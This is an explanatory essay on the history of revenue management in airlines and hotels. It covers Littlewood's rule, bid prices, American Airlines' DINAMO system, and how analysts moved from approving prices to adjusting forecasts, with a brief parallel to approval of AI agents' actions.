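# How human sign-off faded from hotel and airline revenue management systems

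## What a revenue management system decides and what a person can sign off

Revenue management is the practice of deciding how much of a fixed, perishable stock, such as the seats on a flight or a hotel's rooms on a given night, to sell at which price and when. Airlines developed the practice from the 1970s onwards, and hotels, car rental firms and cruise lines followed. Most of the daily work now runs through a revenue management system, software that forecasts demand and computes prices or their availability. An employee, called an analyst at airlines and usually a revenue manager at hotels, oversees the system for a set of flights, markets or hotels.

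Sign-off means a person's approval of a particular decision before it takes effect. Over about forty years, people in both industries stopped giving it for most of these decisions. In some firms it moved to forecasts, unusual cases or price limits, and many hotel managers still approve prices by hand. A similar question has now come up with AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code, sending email or buying things. Someone has to decide which of those actions need approval in advance. What sign-off could mean in revenue management depends on what the software computes and where a person can step in.

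### Why one flight has many fares

An airline cannot add seats to a flight at short notice, and an empty seat is worth nothing once the plane has left. An empty hotel room is likewise worth nothing once the night has passed. McGill and van Ryzin point out in *Revenue Management* (1999) that an airline that maximises revenue usually comes close to maximising profit, because most of a flight's costs stay the same whether or not the last seat sells.

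Customers also differ in what they will pay. A family planning a holiday can book early and may stay at home if the fare is high, while someone flying to a business meeting tends to book late and will pay much more. Airlines therefore divide a cabin's seats into fare classes, each with its own fare and restrictions. For example, requiring passengers to book three weeks ahead keeps most business travellers out of a cheap class. The airline must then decide how many seats to sell in each class. If it sells too many cheap seats early, it has to turn away late customers who would pay the full fare, but if it holds too many seats back, it flies with some of them empty.

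*An Introduction to Revenue Management* (van Ryzin and Talluri, 2005) lists several conditions that make revenue management worthwhile, including varied customers, uncertain demand, inflexible supply, good data systems, and managers who trust the science enough to use it. It also stresses scale. A large airline may run thousands of flights a day and serve hundreds of thousands of origin-destination pairs, each at dozens of prices, and it faces the whole problem again for every departure date over hundreds of days ahead.

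### The four steps

The work falls into four steps: setting fares, forecasting, optimising and controlling availability.

Setting fares has long been the most manual of these decisions in airlines. A pricing department draws up a menu of fares for each route and attaches the restrictions. Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues (2021), in *Organizational Structure and Pricing*, studied a large US airline from the inside and found that its optimising software only allocated seats among fares the pricing department had already set, using forecasts that a separate revenue management department was responsible for. From job listings, they concluded that all major airlines divide the work this way, as do hotels, cruise lines and car rental firms. Job listings are decent evidence of who is responsible for what, but much weaker evidence of how often anyone intervenes.

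Forecasting means estimating how many customers will ask for each fare class, and when. Past sales are an imperfect guide because the airline usually has no record of the customers it turned away after a class closed, so the software has to estimate that missing demand. An analyst can raise the forecast for the week of a trade fair, exclude data from a strike, or choose a comparable route to stand in for a new one that has no history. When McGill and van Ryzin surveyed the field, most of airlines' detailed forecasts used fairly simple averages of past bookings, and analysts intervened only in exceptional cases, such as for critical markets or before a price change.

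In the optimising step, the system uses fares, forecasts and capacity to set controls. One common control is the booking limit, the maximum number of seats that can be sold in a fare class. An analyst can replace a limit with another number or adjust the values the system uses to calculate it.

Customers encounter revenue management when it controls availability. The reservation system receives a request, compares it with the controls and reports whether the class is open or closed. McGill and van Ryzin cite five thousand transactions a second at peak times for a large reservation system, which leaves milliseconds for each response. No revenue management system of that period evaluated each request in full; airlines computed the limits beforehand and the reservation system looked them up. An analyst can still close or reopen a class on a particular flight. But nobody could approve each sale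 at that speed, so a person could at most sign off the limits used to accept or refuse sales.

Hotels often work with prices more directly than airlines do. Their software may propose a single price for a type of room on a given arrival date, whereas an airline opens and closes classes with fixed fares. The difference matters less to the customer, because when an airline closes its cheapest class, the lowest fare on offer goes up even though nobody has changed a fare.

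### Littlewood's rule

The oldest formula for the optimising step comes from Ken Littlewood, who worked at BOAC, a forerunner of British Airways. BOAC had begun offering lower fares to passengers who booked at least 21 days ahead, and it needed to know how many seats to keep for those who booked later at the full fare. Littlewood's 1972 paper *Forecasting and control of passenger bookings*, reprinted in a journal in 2005, introduced the aim of maximising a flight's revenue instead of its number of passengers.

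The reasoning takes one seat at a time. Suppose that x seats remain and a customer asks for the low fare. If the airline accepts, it collects the low fare for certain. If it refuses, it will sell the last of those x seats at the high fare only if at least x high-fare customers turn up. The expected value of keeping that seat is therefore the high fare multiplied by the probability that high-fare demand reaches x. This probability is large when few seats remain and small when many do, so there is a crossover point. The airline should protect y seats for the high fare, where

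P(high-fare demand > y) = low fare / high fare.

For example, a flight might have 100 seats, a high fare of 400 and a low fare of 150. The airline might forecast high-fare demand as a normal distribution with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10. The ratio of the fares is 150/400, or 0.375, so the airline reserves the number of seats that high-fare demand has a 37.5% chance of exceeding. In a normal distribution, that number is about 0.32 standard deviations above the mean, which gives 40 + 0.32 × 10, or about 43 seats. The booking limit for the low fare is the remaining 57.

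Comparing the 43rd and 44th seats shows why the airline should protect 43. The 43rd has a 38% chance of selling at 400, so keeping it is worth about 153, slightly more than the 150 the airline could get now at the low fare. A 44th would have a 34% chance and be worth about 138, so the airline should sell it at the low fare.

On a flight where 40 high-fare customers appear, three of the protected seats leave empty. The rule is working as intended, because holding seats that sometimes go empty allows more full-fare sales on other flights. But an analyst who looks at a single departure with empty seats could easily conclude that the limit was wrong.

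If the low fare rises to 250, the airline protects just under 37 seats instead of 43, fewer than the average high-fare demand, because a certain low-fare sale is now worth more. If the fares stay as they were but the forecast becomes less certain, with the standard deviation doubling to 20, the airline protects about 46. If an analyst raises the mean of the forecast from 40 to 50, the airline protects 53 seats and the low-fare limit falls to 47. An analyst can therefore greatly influence what customers pay by changing a forecast, without setting a limit or approving a price.

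The rule assumes that low-fare customers book before high-fare customers, that the two demands are statistically independent, and that a customer who finds the low fare closed does not buy the high one. Van Ryzin and Talluri accept the order of booking as a reasonable approximation, but they call the assumption about closed fares a weakness, since restrictions never separate customers perfectly. If some of the people whom the airline refuses at 150 would pay 400, the rule protects too few seats. An analyst who knows a particular market therefore has a real reason to intervene, though intervening may not help.

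Most flights have more than two fare classes. A widely used shortcut treats all the higher classes as one class with an average fare, then applies Littlewood's rule to that class and the one below. In one set of studies that van Ryzin and Talluri cite, this came within 0.5% of the best possible revenue. They report that many practitioners saw little point in a more exact calculation and expected to gain more from better data and forecasts. If those practitioners were right, analysts' time was also better spent on the forecast.

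### Bid prices

A bid price is the system's estimate of what one more unit of capacity is worth, and the airline does not offer a fare below it. On a single flight, this is another form of Littlewood's rule. In the example above, when 44 seats are left, the next seat is worth about 138, so the fare of 150 stays open. When 43 are left, the next seat is worth about 153, so the fare closes. It closes after 57 low-fare sales, the same number the booking limit would have allowed.

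The advantage appears when a customer needs more than one unit. A passenger with a connection takes a seat on two flights and may displace a different customer on each. The system adds up the bid prices of the flights and compares the total with the fare for the whole journey. If the bid prices are 120 for the first flight and 90 for the second, the airline refuses a through fare of 200 because it is below 210, but accepts a fare of 130 for the first flight alone. A hotel can treat a stay of several nights in the same way, with a bid price for each night. Airlines have commonly calculated bid prices by solving a linear programme, an optimisation over the whole network that shows how much extra revenue another seat on each flight would bring.

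Bid prices need frequent updating. van Ryzin and Talluri note that a fixed threshold is a somewhat dangerous control, because the system would go on selling seats to every class above it, however few remained. The usual remedy is a table that gives a bid price for each number of seats left. If a person has to approve each new set of bid prices, the system keeps selling seats under the old set until they do. American Airlines' DINAMO system, in full use from January 1985, controlled discounts on thousands of departures at once, and at that scale even a short wait for each one adds up.

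### Five roles for a person

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), separate four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which can have its own level of automation. Pricing in revenue management should also be described function by function, rather than simply as automated or not, because a firm may fully automate its forecasts and still have a person put every price on sale.

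At any one step, a person's role can take five forms. They differ most in what happens when the person does nothing.

| Role | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Setting each price | Chooses the price or availability, perhaps with information from the system | The old price stays |
| Approving each recommendation | Accepts, changes or rejects what the system proposes | The old price stays |
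| Reviewing exceptions | Looks only at cases that the system flags as unusual | Routine outputs take effect; flagged ones wait or go through, depending on the set-up |
| Setting limits | Fixes a minimum and a maximum | The system moves prices within the existing limits |
| Auditing results | Examines bookings and revenue afterwards | The system's prices stand |

A recommendation here means a price or availability that takes effect only if a person accepts it. Under automatic publishing, which vendors often call autopilot, the system puts its price on sale without waiting for anyone to accept it. The important break in the table is therefore between approving recommendations and reviewing exceptions. A busy or absent manager delays price changes in the rows above that break but has no effect on routine prices in the rows below it.

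Firms mix these roles. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023) mention in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* that some vendors of pricing software publish a price automatically if it falls within an agreed range and ask for approval if it falls outside. An airline analyst might set fares by hand, review forecasts by exception and see availability only in a report the next morning. Van Ryzin and Talluri describe review by exception as the normal design by 2005, with systems handling routine decisions and analysts stepping in only in response to a flag or alert.

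### Override rate and acceptance rate

Evidence on how people use these systems often includes two figures, the override rate and the acceptance rate. A person overrides the system by replacing its forecast, availability or price with another value. The override rate is the share of system outputs that people change, and the acceptance rate is the share of recommendations that people adopt unchanged. Neither rate means much unless the reader knows which outputs or recommendations were counted.

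If a hotel system produces 1,000 recommendations in a week and the manager opens 100 of them, adopts 80 and changes 20, the acceptance rate is 80% of the recommendations opened but 8% of all recommendations. The override rate is likewise 20% or 2%. Real figures can be just as far apart. Garcia and colleagues found that hotel managers copied the recommendation exactly in 84% of their price updates, but on a given day they updated only 3.8% of the combinations of room and arrival date.

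If the system needs approval, rooms covered by the 900 recommendations that the manager never opened keep their old prices, and customers see 80 of the system's new prices. If the system publishes automatically and the manager makes the same 20 changes, customers see 980. The override rate is 2% of all outputs in both cases.

An analyst who changes one forecast may shift the availability of many fares over several weeks, but a count of overrides at the availability step would miss that change. A low override rate also doesn't show whether the analyst checked every output and agreed with it or did not review them.

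## Airlines automate seat allocation, 1972 to 1992

Most airlines had no software that set booking limits until the 1980s, so their analysts had no computed limits to override before then. Earlier mathematical work on reservations dealt mainly with overbooking, which means selling more seats than a plane has because some passengers cancel or don't show up. *A Brief History of Revenue Management and Pricing*, from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research (the use of mathematics to improve business decisions), traces this work at American Airlines to the mid-1960s. Overbooking methods were meant to fill the plane. In 1972, Ken Littlewood at BOAC proposed a rule meant to increase revenue instead.

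For a flight with two fares, a clerk could use Littlewood's rule to work out the limit by hand in a few minutes, with a forecast and a printed table of the normal distribution. The pressure to automate came from the number of flights and fares that needed a limit, which grew quickly at American Airlines after 1977.

### American's discount fares

Until the late 1970s, US airlines had to file a request with a federal regulator, the Civil Aeronautics Board, to change any price. The Board began to relax its rules in 1977, and American introduced its first Super Saver fare that year. Congress deregulated the industry in 1978. INFORMS credits the idea for the fare to Robert Crandall, then American's finance chief and later its chief executive. Most of the airline's flights left with empty seats, and carrying one more passenger cost almost nothing. Crandall wanted to sell these "surplus seats"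 to people who would otherwise stay at home, such as families on holiday and students visiting their parents, while business travellers kept paying the old fare.

He separated the two groups with restrictions. Super Saver customers had to book 30 days ahead and stay over a weekend. The Ultimate Super Saver of 1985 also required booking 30 days ahead, carried a steep cancellation fee and applied only to round trips with a Saturday night away. Business travellers booked later and wanted to spend weekends at home, so they kept paying more for the same coach seats. None of these conditions reflected the cost of carrying a passenger. In 1987 the Los Angeles Times reported in *Wading Through 'Wacko' Airline Prices* that the new fares baffled nearly everyone, including reservation clerks.

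Restrictions determine who can buy a cheap fare but not how many people buy it, so a busy flight also needed a limit on cheap seats. An airline could avoid setting limits by discounting only its quiet flights, switching the fares on and off by hand. After deregulation, this no longer worked for American, because a new competitor, People Express, sold cheap tickets on the busiest routes. People Express flew a single type of aircraft with non-union staff and trained its gate agents to double as flight attendants. American's costs were too high for a general price war, and INFORMS describes the risk of bankruptcy as real. American needed discounts across its network, with a separate limit on each flight.

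### More decisions than analysts could make

The fullest account of what followed is *Marketplace Engineers at Work* (2024) by Guillaume Yon, a historian of economics who interviewed about 50 of the engineers and scientists who built such airline systems. American hired hundreds of analysts and gave each a set of flights. For every flight, they had to decide how many seats to offer in each fare class, beginning a year before departure. By the mid-1980s, coach alone had at least three classes: the full fare, the Super Saver and the Ultimate Super Saver. According to Yon, the analysts struggled with these decisions.

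American had also reorganised its network around hubs, airports where passengers change planes, which let it serve many more pairs of cities with the same number of flights. A passenger who landed in Dallas could connect to more than 30 other flights, and each of those journeys had at least three coach fares. The seats on one flight from Los Angeles to Dallas were therefore on sale at 93 or more fares, three local and at least 90 connecting.

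Connecting fares also meant that an analyst could no longer judge a flight by itself. Suppose the full fare from Los Angeles to Dallas is 310 and a discounted ticket from Los Angeles to Miami, changing in Dallas, is 380. If the flight from Dallas to Miami has plenty of empty seats, the airline earns more by giving the last seat out of Los Angeles to the Miami passenger. If the Miami flight will fill up with customers paying 230, the connecting passenger displaces one of them and adds only 150, so the airline should hold the seat for someone flying only to Dallas. The analyst in charge of the Los Angeles flight therefore needs to know how the Miami flight and the 30 or so other connecting flights are selling, and has to check again as bookings come in.

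In *Revenue Impacts of Airline Yield Management*, a master's thesis at MIT, Mak (1992) quotes a figure of 38 million seats that American's analysts were responsible for at any one time. ("Yield management" was the usual name for revenue management in those years.) Yon puts the number of analysts in the "hundreds". If there were 400, for example, each was responsible for an average of 95,000 seats, or more than 600 departures of a 150-seat plane.

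Yon concludes that people could not make these decisions efficiently at such a scale, and dates management's order to automate them to 1982 or 1983. He interviewed the people who built the software, and the analysts might have described their own work more kindly, but the scale of the task supports the engineers' account. American was not unusual in relying on people for so long. Peter Belobaba surveyed airlines for his MIT doctoral thesis, *Air travel demand and airline seat inventory management* (1987), and found that seat control was still ad hoc and depended heavily on human judgement.

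### How DINAMO worked

American's system was called DINAMO, short for "dynamic inventory and maintenance optimizer". Its designers, Smith, Leimkuhler and Darrow, described it in *Yield Management at American Airlines* (1992). They found the whole problem too large to solve at once, so they split it into three: overbooking, discount allocation (how many seats to sell at a discount) and traffic management (the mix of local and connecting passengers). DINAMO then combined the three solutions to calculate the number of seats on sale.

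Sources disagree about when American began to use DINAMO. Some accounts say it was in full use in January 1985. *Marketplace Engineering*, a conference abstract based partly on 50 interviews, says that American turned it on in 1986, and Yon says it was fully operational in 1988. American probably introduced the system in stages, since INFORMS dates a first optimiser for two fare classes to 1982 and the complete system to 1988.

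American Airlines started from SABRE, the reservation system it had developed with IBM and put into full operation in 1964. From the mid-1970s, travel agents could use it to see flights and book seats from their own terminals. SABRE recorded the bookings in every fare class on every flight, which gave American's engineers years of data for forecasting. It also accepted or refused each booking request, but it controlled seats flight by flight, regardless of whether a passenger was going only as far as Dallas or on to Miami.

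The engineers kept this structure but changed what went into it, using a method called virtual nesting. They grouped the fares on each flight into "buckets" by their value to that flight, regardless of the fare's name or final destination. To value a connecting fare, the system took the whole fare and subtracted the opportunity cost of the seat on the other flight, which was the revenue the airline could expect from selling that seat to someone else. A linear programme covering the network could calculate these costs.

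In the example above, the Miami ticket costs 380. If the flight from Dallas to Miami is quiet and a seat on it is worth only 20, the ticket is worth 360 on the flight from Los Angeles and goes into a high bucket with the local full fare of 310. If the Miami flight is busy and a seat on it is worth 230, the ticket is worth 150 and goes into a low bucket with cheap local fares. For the flight from Dallas to Miami, the system subtracted the value of a seat on the flight from Los Angeles instead, so a ticket could be in a high bucket on one flight and a low one on the other.

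The forecast then estimated how many customers would ask for each bucket on each flight, and what they would pay on average. An optimiser used these estimates to allocate seats to the buckets, extending Littlewood's comparison from two fares to several buckets. The computers of the time could not solve the problem exactly, and Yon notes that the engineers had to devise new approximations.

When a travel agent asked for the discounted ticket to Miami, SABRE checked the ticket's bucket on both flights and sold it only if both buckets had seats left. An analyst could influence the result only beforehand, by changing the forecast or the number of seats in a bucket.

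Virtual nesting also made those numbers harder for a person to judge. An analyst could compare a limit of 40 Super Saver seats with the previous year's Super Saver sales, but a 40-seat limit on a bucket covered a mix of local and connecting fares that changed as other flights filled up. To judge whether 40 was sensible, the analyst would have needed much of the information the software had used to calculate it. Approving every limit would have taken a lot of time and might have caught few mistakes.

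### What analysts still reviewed

Before DINAMO, American's staff used SABRE to compare the bookings in each fare category with the predicted rate, and adjusted the number of seats themselves. Review by exception began with DINAMO. The system identified problem flights, and analysts fixed them with software that let them examine a single flight and rerun the optimisation, according to Donovan's *Yield Management in the Airline Industry* (2005).

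American seems to have gone directly from analysts who set limits to analysts who handled exceptions. The histories of DINAMO don't describe a period in which the software proposed each limit and an analyst accepted or rejected it. People stopped making the routine decisions at about the time the software started making them. This differs from the idea of fading sign-off, which suggests that people approved recommendations more and more quickly until approval became a formality.

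Donovan also reports that analysts became 30% more productive and that spoilage, the industry's word for seats that fly empty when the airline could have sold them, was an estimated 3%. He takes both figures from an earlier account by Voneche and does not say how they were measured. If the productivity figure is roughly right, work that had needed 100 analysts needed about 77 afterwards. That is a surprisingly small saving if the software had taken over all the routine work, which suggests that analysts still spent much of their day on individual flights. Mak, writing in January 1992, still describes airline staff who constantly monitor and adjust the seats in each fare class, and quotes a comparison with securities traders, whose many small decisions add up to large profits.

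Donovan does not report what share of flights DINAMO flagged or how often analysts changed the result, so there is no override rate for the first large system of this kind. The research literature is not much help either. Talluri, Castejon and colleagues (2009), in *Proving the performance of a new revenue management system*, point out that although revenue management software can do anything from supplying analysts with tidy data to making every decision, academic models largely assume complete automation.

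### Whether anyone had checked

*Yield Management at American Airlines* reports that the new methods brought the airline an estimated $1.4 billion over three years and were expected to bring more than $500 million a year after that. The estimate comes from an interested party, since the paper's record shows that Smith and both co-authors worked for American Airlines Decision Technologies, a company the airline had created to sell SABRE and similar tools to other firms. INFORMS's *American Airlines* quotes a more general estimate from Thomas Cook, who headed operations research at American and said in 1989 that an effective system could add five to seven per cent to revenue. The same page records that Smith and colleagues won the 1991 Franz Edelman Award for the work. The award is good evidence that specialists admired the work, but the financial figures all come from American.

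Mak found that researchers had paid little attention to how much revenue these systems added. Many things outside an airline's control also affect its revenue, so a good year after a new system arrives does not show that the system works. Mak therefore simulated bookings on a single flight and compared methods of setting limits with having no limits and with an upper bound on revenue. Almost any sensible limits will bring in more revenue than selling seats to whoever asks first, and competent analysts would have captured part of that gain by hand. An airline deciding whether people should keep setting limits would therefore need to know how much revenue the software added beyond what its analysts already achieved.

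In early 1987, Western Airlines tested automatic booking limits against its manual methods on a sample of actual flights. Western's system used expected marginal seat revenue, Belobaba's extension of Littlewood's rule to several fare classes, to set the limits and revise them automatically as departure approached. The automatic limits brought in more total revenue. The flights carried more passengers, who paid less on average, apparently because Western's analysts had been holding back too many seats for customers who never came.

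In *Application of a Probabilistic Decision Model to Airline Seat Inventory Control*, Belobaba (1989) calls the improvement significant, although the system left out several important parts of the problem. It counts in the software's favour that even an incomplete model beat experienced staff, but the test covered a sample of flights at one airline, and Belobaba had designed the method.

These dates bear on whether large airlines stopped approving each decision before anyone had measured whether the software deserved that trust. The number of decisions is a good explanation for why they stopped, though competition also mattered. American could have kept setting its limits by hand if it had offered fewer discounts on fewer flights, but People Express made that dangerous. INFORMS goes further and says that DINAMO put People Express out of business in 1987, but it also dates the complete system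 to 1988. The earlier optimiser may have contributed.

The claim about measurement is too strong. The evidence supports only the claim that American committed itself to automatic limits before there was public evidence that they beat manual ones, and that the first such evidence favoured the software. American decided to automate in about 1982, some five years before Western's test, so it did not wait for a published comparison between software and analysts. It may have run private comparisons, and its technology company did develop a way of measuring how much of the available revenue an airline captured, which Mak applied to his simulations. Western's result also came before American had finished DINAMO, if 1988 is the right date.

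Western's test compared two complete methods, so it could not show which of the analysts' interventions were worth keeping. To find out, an airline would have had to let analysts change some of the flights its system flagged and leave the rest alone. Neither American nor Western appears to have published such a trial, though American's analysts continued to correct flagged flights.

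## Airline analysts adjust forecasts instead of approving prices, 1992 to 2022

After American Airlines switched on DINAMO, its analysts still corrected the flights that the system flagged. Over the next thirty years, analysts at large airlines kept wide powers to intervene, but they changed forecasts and other figures instead of approving prices. Each airline's system used those figures to work out which fares to offer, then applied the results without waiting for approval.

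### What an analyst could change

An established airline let researchers watch while it replaced its software. The airline had used revenue management for more than 25 years and controlled ticket sales for over 6,000 departures a day. One researcher worked there as an analyst for three months, then spent more than a year as an observer in the IT department preparing the switch. Another took part in company training over four years. The researchers also read internal manuals and interviewed four analysts with 2 to 16 years' experience. Four interviews are too few to show how common an opinion was, even at this airline, but the researchers knew the job well enough to check what people told them.

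Filing fares was still mostly manual because the airline thought pricing needed a feel for the market. Analysts entered a fare for each fare class and each pair of cities after considering competitors' offers, the local economy and the airline's own flight times and conditions. They then watched ticket sales and revised the fares if sales were disappointing. A person therefore chose every fare, but nobody approved the one a particular customer saw, because that depended on which classes the system had open at the time.

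At the other steps, the system did the calculation and an analyst could change it:

| What the system calculated | What an analyst could do |
|---|---|
| Demand forecast | Pick a similar route to stand in for a new one, mark a trade fair or school holiday, raise or lower expected demand, exclude sales data from a strike |
| Bid price for each flight | Add an amount, multiply by a factor, or set an upper or lower bound |
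| Adjusted fare for each class | Change it, or write rules that depend on the days left or the bookings so far |
| Overbooking limit | Change how the system weighs extra sales against the cost of turning passengers away |
| Availability | Limit or extend sales of a class on one flight, accept people from the waiting list |

An adjusted fare allows for customers who would have paid more but buy the cheap ticket when it is available. The system estimates the revenue the airline loses this way, subtracts it from the fare, and opens the class only if the remainder exceeds the bid price. For example, a fare of 150 with a deduction of 40 has an adjusted fare of 110, so the class stays closed if the bid price is 120. An analyst who expects the flight to sell poorly could open the class by multiplying the bid price by 0.9, which lowers it to 108. Cutting the deduction to 25 would also open it, and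 lowering the forecast might. The customer sees a fare of 150 in every case. However, lowering the forecast can also change what the airline offers to people on connecting journeys, a much wider effect than opening one class on one flight.

Analysts could also overrule each other. Under the old software, one department filed fares and adjusted forecasts, and a second department handled everything after that and could undo the first one's work. When the second department noticed odd availability, it had to ask the first to look for a fault in the forecast. The analysts found these exchanges slow and laborious. With the new software, the airline put one group in charge of markets and another in charge of flights, and the flight analysts had the last word. The number of analysts stayed the same. Some of the airline's experts expected better software to eventually reduce adjustments. The researchers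 doubted this because the airline employed analysts to find faults in the system, and the analysts had become very good at finding them.

People at this airline could override any output, but the system's figures stood without sign-off unless an analyst changed them. With 6,000 departures a day, the airline could hardly have made each output wait for a person.

The analysts also found it hard to tell whether a forecast was right and how the system would react if they changed it. Afterwards they could hardly assess the effect, because they did not know what would have happened without their change. For example, if an analyst raised the forecast for the week of a trade fair and the flights sold out at high fares, the system might have closed the cheap classes anyway as the bookings came in. FLYR, a vendor of airline pricing software, says that analysts using typical systems adjust the remaining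 demand without knowing the effect on price, because the system calculates the price later. Someone approving a price would at least see it. FLYR wants to sell an alternative, but the airline's own analysts had the same complaint.

### Raising forecasts to raise prices

A large US airline gave Hortaçsu and colleagues records of about 300,000 flights on 470 domestic routes over two years, along with its demand models, its analysts' adjustments to forecasts and the code that allocated seats. The researchers found that the analysts systematically inflated the forecasts. On average, forecast bookings exceeded actual bookings by 15%. The gap was nearly 25% early in the booking period and shrank to 8% near departure. At 120 days before departure, the forecast was too high for 79% of flights.

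The analysts knew about this large, consistent error, though it looks like poor forecasting. They thought the system set prices too low, and there were good reasons to agree with them.

The airline's pricing rule had hardly changed in 25 years. It divided the time before departure into only two periods, today and everything after today, and ignored the fact that the airline would recalculate the next day. A seat held back today can still be sold cheaply next week if demand is weak, so holding it back is less risky than the rule assumed. The rule also treated each flight separately. Someone who finds the 9 a.m. flight too expensive may take the same airline's 11 a.m. flight, so refusing a cheap fare does not always lose the customer. Both omissions tend to make the rule undervalue seats.

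The fare menu caused another problem. The pricing department often filed very low fares, and the rule offered the lowest one whenever a flight had plenty of seats left. Demand is inelastic when a 1% price rise loses less than 1% of customers, so a higher price would bring in more revenue. For example, if 50 people buy at 100 and 48 would buy at 110, the airline gives up 280 by charging 100. Hortaçsu and colleagues calculated from the airline's own demand models that demand was inelastic at its lowest fares in 98% of cases, compared with 38% at the prices customers actually saw. Inflated forecasts probably explain only part of the difference, since the rule would not have offered the lowest fare every time even without the inflation.

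The analysts could change the forecast, but they could not rewrite the rule or delete another department's fares. In the earlier example of a 100-seat flight with fares of 400 and 150, raising the mean forecast of high-fare demand from 40 to 50 increases the seats protected under Littlewood's rule from about 43 to about 53 and cuts the low-fare limit from 57 to 47. Early on, the US airline's forecasts were inflated by about the same proportion, 25%.

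Neither fare has changed, but the 48th person who asks for the cheap ticket now has to pay 400 or go elsewhere. The inflated forecast also raises the bid price, which is the expected revenue from the last seat. When 50 seats are left, the unadjusted forecast gives a 16% chance of selling the last one at 400, so the bid price is about 63 and the low fare stays open. With the inflated forecast, the chance is 50%, so the bid price rises to 200 and the low fare closes.

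Whether 53 is a better number than 43 depends on something that Littlewood's rule leaves out, namely how many people would pay the high fare if the low one were closed. Suppose 30% of them would. Refusing a low-fare customer is then worth 0.3 × 400, or 120, plus a 70% chance of still having the seat to sell later. The airline should refuse as long as

120 + 0.7 × 400 × P(high-fare demand > y) > 150,

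that is, as long as the probability is above 30/280, or about 11%. With the honest mean of 40, this protects about 52 seats. The analyst's false forecast, fed into a rule that ignores these customers, gives almost the right answer.

The correction is crude, though, because the right amount depends on the seats and time remaining, and the analysts most often scaled the forecasts for several routes at once. Hortaçsu and colleagues tested it by simulation, using demand estimates for 39 routes on which the airline had no nonstop competitor. They multiplied the forecasts by factors between 0.25 and 5 and ran the airline's actual pricing rule on the results. Revenue fell when they inflated the forecasts less than the analysts had, and rose slightly when they inflated them more, but the bias had to increase by over 50% to raise revenue by less than 1%. The airline tracked forecast bias as a measure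 of performance, which probably discouraged analysts from going that far.

The researchers also simulated having the pricing department remove fares that were too low according to the demand models. Correcting this one part of the process reduced revenue by about 5%, because the demand models were themselves wrong.

This is good evidence that the analysts as a group were right to distrust the rule. It is much weaker evidence that they could tell which flights needed adjustment, since a programmer could have built a similar scaling factor into the code. Hortaçsu and colleagues estimate that the best possible dynamic pricing would bring in 14% more revenue than the existing practice. Leisure travellers would also have been better off under it, because the existing practice raised the early fares that they mostly paid, but business travellers would have been worse off.

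### Whether intervention paid

The Littlewood example shows roughly how much revenue is at stake when an analyst changes the forecast for one flight. Assume that there are plenty of low-fare customers and, as in the original rule, that none of them would pay more. If a trade fair has raised mean high-fare demand to 50 and the analyst raises the forecast to match, expected revenue rises from about 25,200 to 26,000, or by 3%. If the mean is still 40, the same change lowers expected revenue from about 23,500 to 22,900, or by nearly 3%. An analyst making such changes therefore needs to be right a little under half the time to break even.

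Zeni's *The value of analyst interaction with revenue management systems* (2003) describes an experiment at US Airways that separated the analysts' effect on revenue from the system's. It concluded that analysts added up to 3% in revenue. At an airline with revenue of $5 billion, 3% is $150 million a year, far more than the analysts' salaries. That figure is a maximum, however, and the average could be much lower. The result also comes from one airline and the system it used around 2003. It is still the most direct evidence that people improved on the software, because it isolated the analysts' contribution, which Western's 1987 comparison of complete methods had not done.

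In *Passenger Demand Forecasting In Scheduled Transportation*, Banerjee, Morton and Akartunalı (2019) reviewed 120 works and found only two on expert judgement, one of them about cruises. The other, by Mukhopadhyay, Samaddar and Colville (2007), dealt with experts who adjust a statistical forecast for market conditions. Banerjee and colleagues recommend such adjustments because a statistical model cannot account for anything outside its historical data. The argument is sensible, but analysts can have information that the model lacks and still use it badly. The reviewers also asked several researchers to share their data and received no positive reply, which helps explain why evidence builds up slowly in this field.

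United Airlines ran a cruder test in July 2016, when bookings were coming in strongly. Tom Bacon's *4 metrics for measuring airline revenue performance* quotes the account that United's president, Scott Kirby, gave investors that October. The airline left forecasts alone in one set of markets, doubled the forecast of local demand (passengers who fly only that route) in a second, and raised the forecasts of both local and connecting demand by 20% in a third. The outcomes differed by 0.2%.

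This result is strange. In the Littlewood example, wrongly doubling the mean forecast from 40 to 80 would make the airline protect 83 seats and cost it about a fifth of the flight's expected revenue. If demand really had doubled, the change should have brought a large gain. Bacon, a consultant with 25 years in the airline business, takes the result as a sign that airlines do not understand their own systems. One possible reason he gives is that a system that manages connecting passengers will not give more seats to local ones, however many are forecast, if the local fares are too low. Many of the flights may also have had spare seats, in which case the system did not need to refuse anyone.

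The simulations by Hortaçsu and colleagues support the same conclusion, since large changes to the forecasts changed revenue only slightly. This is hard to reconcile with a 3% gain from analysts, unless US Airways' analysts were good at finding the few flights where a change mattered. United's test could not have detected such skill, because it applied the same change to every flight in a group. According to Bacon, most airlines do not run even this sort of test.

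Practitioners have warned for years that analysts intervene too much. Bacon, in *When RM becomes revenue 'mismanagement'*, describes chief executives who demand lower fares when they see empty seats, then higher fares when they see low average fares, so the airline keeps switching between the two. He advises changing the system's inputs rather than its seat allocations, so that the system can still work out the best allocation. This advice has a drawback, which he partly acknowledges. Analysts who close a fare class directly know what will happen to that class, but they cannot easily predict whether a 5% increase in the forecast for one market will change nothing or push other passengers off the flight.

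In *How to avoid bias when revenue management is a 'human activity'*, Bacon lists fear of empty seats as one bias and adds that many vendors caution against too much intervention. Everybody notices an empty seat, while a full plane looks like a success even if most passengers paid too little. But the analysts studied by Hortaçsu and colleagues erred in the other direction, and so apparently did Western's in 1987, when they held back too many seats for late customers. Analysts do not seem to err in a consistent direction that an airline could simply correct for.

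Bacon, in *Man vs machine on the battlefield of airline revenue management*, goes further and reports that academic studies have found many interventions to be harmful, though he doesn't name the studies. The article also credits groups of about 50 analysts with $1 billion to $2 billion a year at each of the larger airlines, or $20 million to $40 million per analyst. This calculation attributes all the revenue added by the whole system to the analysts. If the system adds 5%, as he assumes, and the analysts themselves contribute at most 3%, as at US Airways, the figure falls to between $12 million and $24 million per analyst, which is still far more than a good analyst would cost.

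Airlines often cannot check whether an analyst's override made a forecast more accurate. Reuters Events' *How to forecast more accurately* explains that the new number often replaces the old one, and the system does not save the original. Some systems also let analysts change the seat allocation without changing the forecast, which makes the forecasts harder to interpret later. Even with better records, accuracy would be an imperfect test of an override. At one airline that inflated its forecasts, the original number was often more accurate, but the altered one earned more revenue.

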